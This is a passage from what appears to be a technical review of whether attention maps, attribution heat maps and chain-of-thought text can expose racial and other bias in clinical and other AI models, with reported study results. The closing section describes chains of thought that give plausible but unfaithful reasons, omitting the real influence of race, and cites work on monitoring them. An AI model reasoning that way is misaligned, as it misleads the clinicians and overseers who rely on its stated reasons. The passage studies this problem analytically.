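An attention map would show "Black" with four times the weight of "pain", even though "pain" supplies 71% of the output and "Black" only 29%. If the figures for the two words were swapped, the map would mislead more dangerously, because "Black" would supply 71% of the output with a weight of just 0.2.

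The direction of the vectors matters too. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure a token's share of the output $o_i$ as

$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos\big(o_i,f(x_j)\big)$$

The double bars mean length, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In the example, both vectors point the same way, so the shares are 0.29 and 0.71. If the vector for "Black" were (−0.3, −0.4), its attention weight would still be 0.8, but the shares would be −0.67 and 1.67 because "Black" would cancel part of what "pain" adds.

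Trained models have many mismatches between a token's attention weight and its contribution. Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT, an early transformer designed to process text, not generate it. BERT gives large weights to punctuation and to the marker that separates two passages, but the vectors at those positions tend to be short, so they contribute little. In models that generate text, the first token often receives a large share of the attention whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) found that the first token's value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in five open models.

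Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that attention weights in Llama-3.1-8B explain 5.5% of the variation in contributions across all tokens and 44.9% without the first token. Leaving out the first token therefore makes an attention map far more informative, but over half of the variation remains unexplained.

Even an exact contribution score measures only a word's share of an attention layer's output. "Black" could supply most of that output but raise the scores of morphine and acetaminophen equally, and so have no effect on the choice between them.

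### Many heads, many layers and mixed positions

The version of BERT that Kobayashi and colleagues studied has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention maps for a single text. Averaging them can hide a head that matters. If one head in a layer gave "Black" a weight of 0.9 and the other 11 gave it none, the layer's average would be 0.075. Showing a doctor all 144 maps would hardly be better, since some would probably support whatever the doctor already suspected.

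After the first layer, the vector at each position also contains information from other words. *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) gives an example from a transformer that assigns billing codes to hospital notes. For the postoperative wound infection code, attention highlighted the word "and". Wu and colleagues split the vector at that position into simpler components, one of which stood for failed wound healing, so the vector apparently contained meaning from the surrounding words. Their method could account for 91% of the highlighted common words, such as "and". That figure is somewhat generous, because they counted a success whenever the code was among the ten most closely linked to an active component.

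In the forearm note, information about race could likewise pass from "Black" to "man" and then to the colon. An attention map from a later layer might then highlight "man" and show little weight on "Black".

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a method called attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original words. It averages the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, $W^{l}$. It then averages that table with the identity matrix $I$, because each position also keeps its own earlier vector, and multiplies the tables for all $L$ layers:

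$$A^{l}=0.5\,W^{l}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=A^{L}A^{L-1}\cdots A^{1}$$

Suppose "man" gives "Black" a weight of 0.6 in the first layer, and the colon gives "man" a weight of 0.8 in the second. The colon never gives weight to "Black" directly. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which halves the two weights to 0.3 and 0.4, then multiplies them to give "Black" a score of 0.12 at the colon.

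Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout had little advantage in a sentiment classifier, where the correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

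Rollout still ignores the value vectors and the MLPs, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not an exact account of the model's internal states. Rollout also produces the same map whichever answer the user wants explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. The maps for morphine and acetaminophen would therefore be identical and couldn't explain why the model preferred one drug to the other.

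In models that write text, no position can draw on later ones, so rollout tends to favour the first tokens. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to generative models and reported an average precision of 23.1 on a question-answering dataset, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates attention and observes the effect.

### Tests on clinical notes

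Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on classifiers that used a BiLSTM, a network that processes text forwards and backwards and was common before transformers. A single attention layer then combined the BiLSTM's outputs. In one example, a classifier classified a film review as negative and gave most weight to the word "waste". When they moved that weight to "was", the prediction hardly changed.

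Two of their datasets came from intensive-care discharge summaries, one for detecting diabetes and the other for telling acute from chronic anaemia. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) extended the tests to five more clinical tasks. Three used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year and which of 25 conditions a patient had. The other two used the records of 7,174 patients at Mass General Hospital to predict readmission for complications after hip or knee surgery.

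The table compares attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. It gives Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the words identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Where a cell has two figures, there is one for each class of patient. The projection model is a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention.

| Task | AUC of LSTM without attention | AUC of LSTM with attention | Correlation with gradients, LSTM | Correlation with gradients, projection model |
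|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.37, 0.38 | 0.65, 0.64 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.33, 0.35 | 0.76, 0.76 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.38, 0.49 | 0.65, 0.60 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.24, 0.33 | 0.59, 0.55 |
| 25 conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.89 |

Attention clearly improved the LSTM's predictions, but its weights agreed only modestly with the gradients. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.24 means that the two measures put 62% of word pairs in the same order, and 0.49 means about 75%, compared with 50% by chance. The projection model's higher figures suggest that part of the disagreement arises because the LSTM mixes information from different words. Each position already contains information from the surrounding words when attention assigns its weight, but the map shows the whole weight on the one word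 printed there.

Jain and colleagues also shuffled the weights at random and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In most cases, very different weights gave nearly the same prediction; one patient's score moved only from 0.694 to 0.699. When they replaced the learned weights with scores from a logistic regression, a much simpler model, the AUC for death within a year fell from 0.83 to 0.80 and the AUC for knee complications rose from 0.79 to 0.81.

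Diabetes was an exception in the earlier study. When the model had detected the disease, shuffling the weights changed its prediction considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those notes are almost decisive, so the prediction depends on whether those words receive high weights. They also acknowledge that gradients are not a perfect standard, and that the many irrelevant words in a long note may have lowered the correlations.

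### The case for attention as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from altered weights. They point out that a model learns its attention together with its other parts, whereas Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights of one text at a time. The average film review in Jain and Wallace's data had 179 words, so they had 179 weights to adjust and only one output to hold steady, which makes it unsurprising that they found alternatives. To show that a trained model's attention is arbitrary, Jain and Wallace would have needed a whole model that makes the same predictions with different weights on every text.

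Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide one explanation of a prediction without providing the only one. A doctor who suspects diabetes might point to a prescription for metformin, which would be a good reason even if a high blood sugar reading in the same note would have been enough by itself. On this view, finding a second set of weights that supports the same prediction doesn't make the first set false or meaningless.

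They proposed four tests of whether attention is informative for a particular model and task. The simplest gives every word an equal weight. On the diabetes task, this lowered the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) from 0.775 to 0.706. On the task of sorting news articles into business and world news, the score barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also retrained the models from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary from that alone. The weights varied considerably for patients without diabetes, which made the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had found seem less remarkable.

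In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter passed the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. Its F1 score for diabetes was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. The LSTM's weights therefore emphasized words that were useful to a different model, which would be hard to explain if the weights were arbitrary.

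Finally, they trained complete rival models to match the original predictions with different attention, and these often succeeded. For diabetes, one rival had the same F1 score as the original, 0.775, although its weights differed by an average of 0.41 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. But when the simpler network used weights from a rival of this kind, its score fell to 0.503, so the rival's attention was much less informative about the task. For anaemia, the rival's weights worked as well in the simpler network as the original ones.

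Attention weights explain predictions best when the model's performance depends on attention, when retraining gives similar weights, when the weights help a simpler model, and when no other model can match the predictions with very different weights. The Diabetes dataset meets some of these conditions but not all. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should worry anyone seeking the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model.

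Their reply is persuasive for some uses of attention. A developer who wants to know which words in discharge summaries tend to indicate diabetes could reasonably consult the weights. Detecting bias is harder, because a good reason for an answer doesn't rule out a biased influence on it. A pain score of 8 is a sound reason to give morphine, and a map that highlights it may be a fair partial explanation, but race could still have affected the choice. The test with the simpler network shows that the highlighted words are useful for the task in general, but not that the original model relied on them for this patient. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can also make attention understate a model's reliance on a sensitive word.

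### Later evidence from transformers

The models in the 2019 dispute were small classifiers from before transformers became common. They had one attention layer and didn't generate text, so the results don't automatically apply to the models hospitals now use. Later work has mostly strengthened the doubts about raw attention weights.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four open language models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on web pages and school mathematics problems rather than clinical notes. They ranked tokens by four measures of importance, then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero. If a measure is faithful, removing the top tokens should harm predictions and removing the bottom ones should have little effect. Raw attention weights performed worst, and the contribution scores that include length and direction performed best.

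In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model was told not to use a certain word. The mention of that word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. The weights on "Do not" were 0.006 in both cases, so the averages did not indicate whether the model would follow the instruction. Similarly, the two versions of the forearm note could have almost identical attention maps and still lead to different drugs, if the difference lay in the value vectors or the MLPs.

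*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defends attention as a way to explain predictions, using a modified version of the weights called efficient attention. Replacing one set of these modified weights with another changed the predictions, contrary to what the 2019 experiments might suggest. This supports explanations based on the modified weights, but most heat maps show the raw weights.

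### Removing whole heads

Researchers can also switch off an attention head and see how the output changes. This tests what the head does, including the effect of its value vectors, and doesn't require interpreting its weights. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, used this approach to look for gender and age bias. CLIP matches images with text and is neither a clinical model nor a generative one. The task was to identify people's occupations from 25,416 photographs covering 42 occupations.

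CLIP labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors. To find the attention heads responsible for this bias, Yasser and colleagues checked whether each head's output resembled CLIP's representation of a gender, such as "woman", and selected four of the 384 heads. They replaced each selected head's output with its average over all the images, so that it no longer depended on the individual photograph.

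The measure of bias, Cramér's V, is 0 when predictions are unrelated to gender and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. Removing the selected heads lowered it from 0.381 to 0.362, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 64.3% to 64.7%. Removing four random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381 on average over ten trials. Removing any part of a model may change its predictions, so this control is good evidence that the selected heads carried some of the gender bias.

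The comparison slightly favors the selected heads. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and kept the one that reduced bias most without lowering accuracy, and they did this on the same images they used to report the result. The random heads were not tuned this way. But the reduction of 0.019 is roughly nine times the standard deviation among the random trials, so the choice of thresholds is unlikely to explain all of it.

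The four heads accounted for only a small part of the overall bias, but they contributed more to the bias for doctors. After they were removed, CLIP labelled 55.3% of the female doctors as nurses, and the share it labelled correctly rose from 13.4% to 29.6%. Removing one head in the last layer produced most of this change. But accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points because CLIP mistook more of them for doctors. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend removing heads to diagnose bias, not to repair it.

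The same procedure failed for age. CLIP recognised 89.3% of young security guards but only 44.8% of older ones. Removing the three heads that seemed most closely tied to age barely changed the overall measure, from 0.224 to 0.222, and made the bias for guards slightly worse. Age bias may be spread over many heads, or the method may have picked the wrong ones. The study covered only the last four layers, so it could have missed heads in earlier layers that pass on information about age.

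Language models may have similar heads. Yasser and colleagues cite work by Vig and colleagues that traced gender-biased predictions in GPT-2, an early text generator, to specific attention heads. For the forearm note, a researcher could replace a head's output with its average over many notes and check whether the racial gap in the morphine rate shrinks. If it does, that is evidence that the head helps produce the gap, even if its attention map gives "Black" almost no weight.

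## Tests of input highlighting on models with a known bias

An attention map shows where a head took information from. Other methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output, either by changing the input or by calculating how the output would respond to a small change. They produce an input attribution, a score for each word or pixel, which software usually displays as highlighting. If the score for "Black" in the forearm note were reliable, a doctor could notice the bias without writing a second version of the note to compare.

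### How the methods score an input

Occlusion removes one part of the input, or covers it with neutral filler, and records how the output changes. In the forearm example, the model gives morphine a probability of 0.40 for the Black patient. The other figures in this table are invented.

| Part removed | Probability of morphine without it | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" | 0.62 | −0.22 |
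| "pain of 8 out of 10" | 0.15 | +0.25 |
| "no allergies" | 0.39 | +0.01 |

The word "Black" lowers the probability of morphine by 22 percentage points, so its score is −0.22. For the white patient, the probability is 0.70. Deleting "white" leaves the same text as deleting "Black", for which the probability is 0.62, so the score for "white" is 0.70 − 0.62 = +0.08. The two scores differ by 0.30, which is the gap measured in the counterfactual audit, so occluding a group word is very close to running an audit.

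Occlusion can fail when a note repeats information. If the forearm note also said "African American" in its header, removing either mention might leave the probability at 0.40, and both would score zero. SHAP handles repetition better. It uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to average a part's effect over every combination of the other parts:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

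Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present. If the probability is 0.62 with neither mention of race and 0.40 with one or both, whichever mention is added first lowers it by 0.22 and the other does not change it. Each mention is added first in half of the orderings, so each gets −0.11.

A note of 100 words has about $10^{30}$ combinations, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP run the model on a sample of them. Tokens are a further difficulty because they can be fragments of words. *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026), which uses SHAP in detecting cognitive impairment from speech, combines their scores into scores for whole words. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) warns that this does not always match how the model processes the text.

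Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, without removing any of it. In a language model, each token is represented by a vector, so its gradient is also a vector. The method must reduce that gradient to a single score by taking either its length or the average of its entries.

A gradient can be zero even for an input that matters. Suppose a score equals the input up to 1 and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, a small change makes no difference, although the score would be 0 without the input. Integrated gradients address this by following a path from a baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

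$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the full score of 1. The result depends on the baseline, though, and no word is clearly equivalent to a black image.

### Why generated text is harder to score

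A classifier gives one score for each label, so it is clear which number to explain. A drafted clinical note may contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, deal with this by keeping the model's original answer fixed. They hide one region of the image, then add up how much the log-probability of each token in that answer falls:

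$$\Delta_c=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ \log p(y_t\mid x,q,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid \tilde{x}_c,q,y_{<t})\big)$$

The answer has $T$ tokens, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The question is $q$, and $\tilde{x}_c$ is the image $x$ without region $c$. Re-scoring a fixed answer avoids the random variation of generating a new one and needs only one forward pass per region.

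This formula has two drawbacks for detecting bias. The total combines the choice of drug with every other word in the answer, so a part of the input could score highly just because it affects the phrasing. The formula also ignores increases in probability when part of the input is removed, which Xiong and colleagues treat as signs of contradictory evidence. If the model gave the Black patient morphine in one run, removing "Black" would make morphine more likely. The formula would then give "Black" a score of zero for that token, even though the word had made the right treatment less likely. It would be better to explain the difference between the logits for morphine and acetaminophen.

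Models that write out their reasoning before answering are even harder to test. The race word might change the reasoning, which might then determine the drug. If the reasoning stays fixed while a method scores the final answer, the race word may appear to have almost no effect. Wang and colleagues left such models out of their experiments in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* because the predictions depended mainly on the intermediate reasoning and not on the input text. This is a serious gap in the evidence because many current models reason before they answer.

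### Planted signals in hand and knee radiographs

It is hard to check whether highlighting is faithful, because nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model relied on. Researchers therefore add an irrelevant signal to the data, train a model to rely on it, and test whether the explanation reveals it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) did this for text classifiers and found that some versions of the methods that other researchers had dismissed revealed planted words better than versions with a stronger reputation.

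In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted signals in medical images. Their models were classifiers, not generative models. One task was to assign a child's hand radiograph to one of five stages of bone development, and the other was to grade osteoarthritis in a knee. The signals were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand task, for example, the tag appeared on the training images of children in the pre-puberty stage.

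Adebayo and colleagues checked whether a model relied on a signal by adding the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as biased if more than 85% of those images moved to the class linked with the signal, and as clean if fewer than 10% moved for each signal. This check is a counterfactual audit, and it identified the biased models without using any explanations.

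They then compared heat maps, using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high:

- **Known signal:** They compared the biased model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high figure is good.
- **Cause for concern:** They compared the biased and clean models' maps of images without the signal. A high figure is bad, because someone looking at ordinary images would see no sign of a problem.
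- **False alarm:** They compared the two models' maps of images with the signal. A high figure is bad, because the clean model would look biased too.

The table gives the range across four methods: gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values when it calculates gradients).

| Signal and image | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
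|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, hand | 0.65–0.81 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Tag, knee | 0.47–0.76 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.45–0.69 |
| Blur, hand | 0.13–0.21 | 0.24–0.64 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Blur, knee | 0.13–0.31 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.58 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was present, with similar results for stripes. The maps mostly failed to reveal the blur, even on images that contained it. Guided backpropagation highlighted a known tag best but also had the highest false-alarm figures.

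When Adebayo and colleagues gave clean models hand images with a tag, the gradient maps had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal map for a biased model. The biased models' own maps scored only slightly higher, at 0.65. For SmoothGrad on knee images, the figures were 0.48 for clean models and 0.49 for biased ones. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could hardly have told whether the model relied on it or the map was a false alarm.

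The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Most are around 0.2 to 0.4, which is weak similarity, so the biased models' maps of ordinary images did differ from the clean models' maps. But a developer usually has no clean version of the model for comparison, and a different map doesn't show what is wrong.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and asked how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The model classified dog breeds, so the study provides little evidence about clinicians. Only some participants knew in advance that the model might rely on irrelevant signals. The table gives their median ratings of the biased model.

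| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

Concept activation measures how sensitive a model is to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. It was the only method that led participants to reject the biased model, and only when they knew what to look for. The other explanations lowered the biased model's median rating from 4 to 3. With SmoothGrad, the median rating for a clean model stayed at 4 among participants who had not been warned, so the highlighting apparently made people somewhat more doubtful of the biased model in particular. But a rating of 3 is neutral and would not necessarily stop anyone from using the model.

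The methods therefore worked, at best, only when the signal was visible and the user already suspected it. A patient's race can be much more like the blur than the tag, because it may affect many parts of a scan or note without being obvious in any of them.

### Why a clean model can look biased

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the false alarms. They trained classifiers to distinguish 4,800 photos of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. A third version had no watermarks.

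The first group of models learned the shortcut. Their area under the curve was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark whichever data the model was trained on, including data without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods assigned to that area, while the training data explained at most 3%. The heat maps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model.

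These results suggest that the methods respond mainly to striking image features. Clark and colleagues recommend re-examining the methods' earlier successes, because a planted shortcut is often visually striking as well as useful to the model. It isn't clear how far this applies to text, which has no edges. In their experiment, testing the models on data with a different pattern of watermarks exposed the shortcut far more clearly than the heat maps did.

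### Signs of bias that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) partly replied to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They argue that the earlier similarity measures are hard to interpret. In one of their tests, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1.000 of perfect heat maps.

Researchers also tested whether a classifier, rather than a person, could detect bias from the heat maps. For each planted signal, they trained 100 biased and 100 clean models on simple images of shapes. The classifier learned from the heat maps of 70 models of each kind, then had to identify the biased models among the remaining 60. Guessing would be 50% accurate. With integrated gradients, the classifier's accuracy was 72% to 83% on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, it was still at least 98%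 accurate when the images neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class linked with it, although people could see nothing unusual in those heat maps.

So heat maps can contain information about a bias that people don't notice. But the classifier had to learn from 70 models with the same planted signal. A hospital with one model and an unknown bias has no such examples, and someone would have to guess the bias to produce them.

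*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) presents a method for medical images that requires fewer models. It checks whether a classifier uses signs of a patient's sex as a shortcut, even signs that people can't see. Besides the model under test, it needs one trained to predict sex from the images and another trained to predict the disease from data balanced by sex. For each model, the method divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank across the test set. If the tested model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced model's ranking would explain, the tested model may be relying on sex.

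On chest X-rays and brain scans, these correlations changed with how closely sex and disease were linked in the training data, as they should if the method works. Achara and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. The method also needs each patient's sex and enough data to train the comparison models. It can find an invisible signal, but only for an attribute someone has chosen to investigate.

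### Highlighting and biased predictions in text

Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied triage teams, ran the most direct test of whether highlighting can detect social bias in language models. They tested 16 versions of input explanations on five models that had to decide whether online comments were hate speech. BERT and RoBERTa are classifiers, while Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B generate text.

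Each comment contained a word that identified a race, gender or religion. Wang and colleagues measured the model's reliance on group identity as the largest absolute score on any such word. They also replaced the group with others and recorded how much the probability of the model's answer changed, which they call individual unfairness. An explanation method is useful for detecting bias if comments with high reliance also tend to have high unfairness. The table shows the correlation between reliance and unfairness for race.

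| Explanation | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Gradient, by length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, by average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, by length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Attention did as well as occlusion for BERT but much worse for Qwen3-4B, which is closer to the models that now draft clinical notes. This fits the earlier doubts about raw attention weights. Even the best correlation for Qwen3-4B, 0.32, explains only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness. Using a vector's length or the average of its entries also made a large difference, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out in an average.

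Highlighting was still useful for deciding which predictions to check. Wang and colleagues flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions with the highest gradient scores. Average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other half, so the flagged half contained about 98% of the total unfairness. The method may work partly by finding borderline cases, since a probability near 50% is easier to shift than one near 0 or 100%.

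The methods that scored best on standard tests of faithfulness were not reliably better at detecting bias. For BERT, averaging integrated gradients gave better faithfulness scores than using their length, but a lower correlation with unfairness (0.45 against 0.57). Wang and colleagues point out that the faithfulness tests measure the effect of masking each word, whereas unfairness depends on the effect of replacing one group with another.

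The explanations were less useful for choosing between models. When models were ranked for fairness by their average reliance on group words, no explanation method consistently did as well as a simple swap test on 200 to 500 validation examples. For the generative models, the swap test perfectly predicted the fairness ranking on new data. Wang and colleagues suggest that training or prompting a model to be fairer also changes its attribution scores, so that scores from different models are not comparable. A hospital choosing between two products would therefore do better to audit both than to compare their heat maps.

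In a small test, they also asked annotators to look at explanations of 48 correct predictions and rate how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The correlation between these ratings and measured unfairness was 0.43 when annotators saw unsigned occlusion scores and 0.40 when they saw attention. It was only 0.12 with the length of the gradient multiplied by the input, even though annotators found this method the easiest to interpret.

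These results are encouraging for some uses, but they don't show that highlighting can replace an audit. Wang and colleagues judged the highlights against individual unfairness, which they measured by swapping the group words. Anyone able to run that test could find the bias directly. Highlighting doesn't necessarily save effort either. Occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B because the model had to run again for each token, while a swap needs one extra run for each alternative group. Gradients took only 0.24 seconds, so they could be used to screen many records quickly before auditing the suspicious ones.

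The method also depended on a list of sensitive words, though the list didn't have to be complete. For gender, five pronouns worked almost as well as the full list of 222 words for each sex. But every comment in the test named a group explicitly, so the experiments did not cover proxies such as dialect. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Sap and colleagues that found hate-speech detectors to be biased against African-American English. A comment in that dialect could get a biased prediction without containing any word on the list.

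Clinical notes have similar proxies. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) discusses stigmatising language in health records, such as "the patient claims to brush their teeth 2x daily". Use of such language differs between demographic groups, so the word "claims" could carry some information about a patient's race. A method that checks only the scores of words like "Black" would miss this proxy.

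Hate speech also differs from medicine in when a fair answer can depend on a person's group. Replacing one religion with another should rarely change whether a comment is hateful, so a high score on the group word is usually suspicious. But in a note about trouble urinating, a high score on the patient's sex may be correct.

### Tests on medical models

Xiong and colleagues carried out one of the few tests of attribution on generative models with medical inputs. They gave chest X-rays to six vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, and asked questions such as whether there was evidence of a certain disease. They kept only the cases where the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding, and did not change it when the editor altered the rest of the image. In those cases, the region showing the finding had almost certainly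 influenced the answer, so a faithful heat map should have highlighted it.

None of the 11 existing methods reliably highlighted the marked region. Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted and marked regions, divided by the total area they cover. On the first of three datasets, average overlap was 3% for attention rollout, 12% for integrated gradients and 22% for occlusion. The best existing method reached 39%, but it did this by highlighting nearly everything. It covered 99.9% of the marked area, but only 39% of what it highlighted was relevant. Choosing a separate highlighting threshold for each model improved the results but did not solve the problem. Many methods did worse when the models reasoned step by step.

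Xiong and colleagues propose a new method that hides whole anatomical regions, such as the left lung, and uses the formula for $\Delta_c$ to find the most important one. Its overlap was 54% on the first dataset, which also supplied the method's list of regions, but 15% on the second, where ordinary occlusion reached 14%. The method might help a radiologist check whether an answer depends on the right organ. It would be less suited to detecting signs of race or sex that are spread across the whole image, and the study didn't test for either.

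Missing information can cause another kind of false highlighting. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) uses the term "phantom attribution" for importance assigned to an input that carries no observed information. An example would be a score for a brain scan the patient never had. This could matter for fairness if some groups are less likely to get the scan.

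*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful clinical example. Cho and colleagues used SHAP to examine a BioClinicalBERT classifier that predicted hospital discharge from clinical notes. SHAP gave high scores to words that explicitly referred to discharge and so partly revealed the answer. Cho and colleagues masked those words and retrained the model. In a preliminary evaluation, its predictions became more cautious and better calibrated (its probabilities matched actual outcomes more closely), but it did not always get better at telling which patients would be discharged.

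Here the researchers used highlighting to choose which words to remove, then tested that choice by retraining the model without them. The same approach could help find proxies for race that an auditor hadn't thought of, but only if somebody recognised them. Words that refer to discharge are easy to recognise as clues to discharge, but human experts could not recognise the clues to race in the redacted notes that Adam and colleagues studied. A doctor could therefore see the crucial phrase highlighted and have no reason to object.

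## Whether a model's written reasoning reveals bias

Highlighted words leave the doctor to work out why they mattered, but many language models now write out their reasons in ordinary sentences before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. If the chain for the forearm note said that Black patients need less pain relief, the doctor could spot the bias at once. But a chain can be plausible without being faithful, like the reasons for the two forearm recommendations, which never mentioned race.

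### How a chain of thought relates to the answer

Later tokens can draw on the chain as well as the note, so the chain can cause the answer, but information from "Black" can also reach the answer directly. If $g$ is the patient's stated group, $x$ the rest of the note, $c$ a chain and $y$ an answer, then

$$P(y\mid x,g)=\sum_c P(c\mid x,g)\,P(y\mid x,g,c)$$

The group can change which chain the model writes, which answer follows a given chain, or both.

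Suppose the model writes one of two chains of reasoning about the forearm. One stresses severe pain and is followed by morphine 90% of the time, while the other stresses safety and is followed by morphine 10% of the time. If the severe-pain chain appears in 75% of runs for the white patient and 37.5% for the Black patient, the morphine rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% for the white patient and 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.1 = 40% for the Black patient. The whole racial gap comes from how often the model writes each chain, although neither chain mentions race. Each chain helps cause the answer but records only part of what produced it, because it omits why the model wrote that chain instead of the other.

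A chain of thought can also justify a conclusion the model has already reached, if the model would have recommended the same drug whatever reasoning it wrote. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that such reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning that shapes the conclusion can be unfaithful.

Researchers have a different test for each way a chain can mislead. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set them out:

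- To detect later justification, testers add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the chain acknowledges it.
- To find out whether the model needs the chain, they cut it short or corrupt it and see whether the answer changes.
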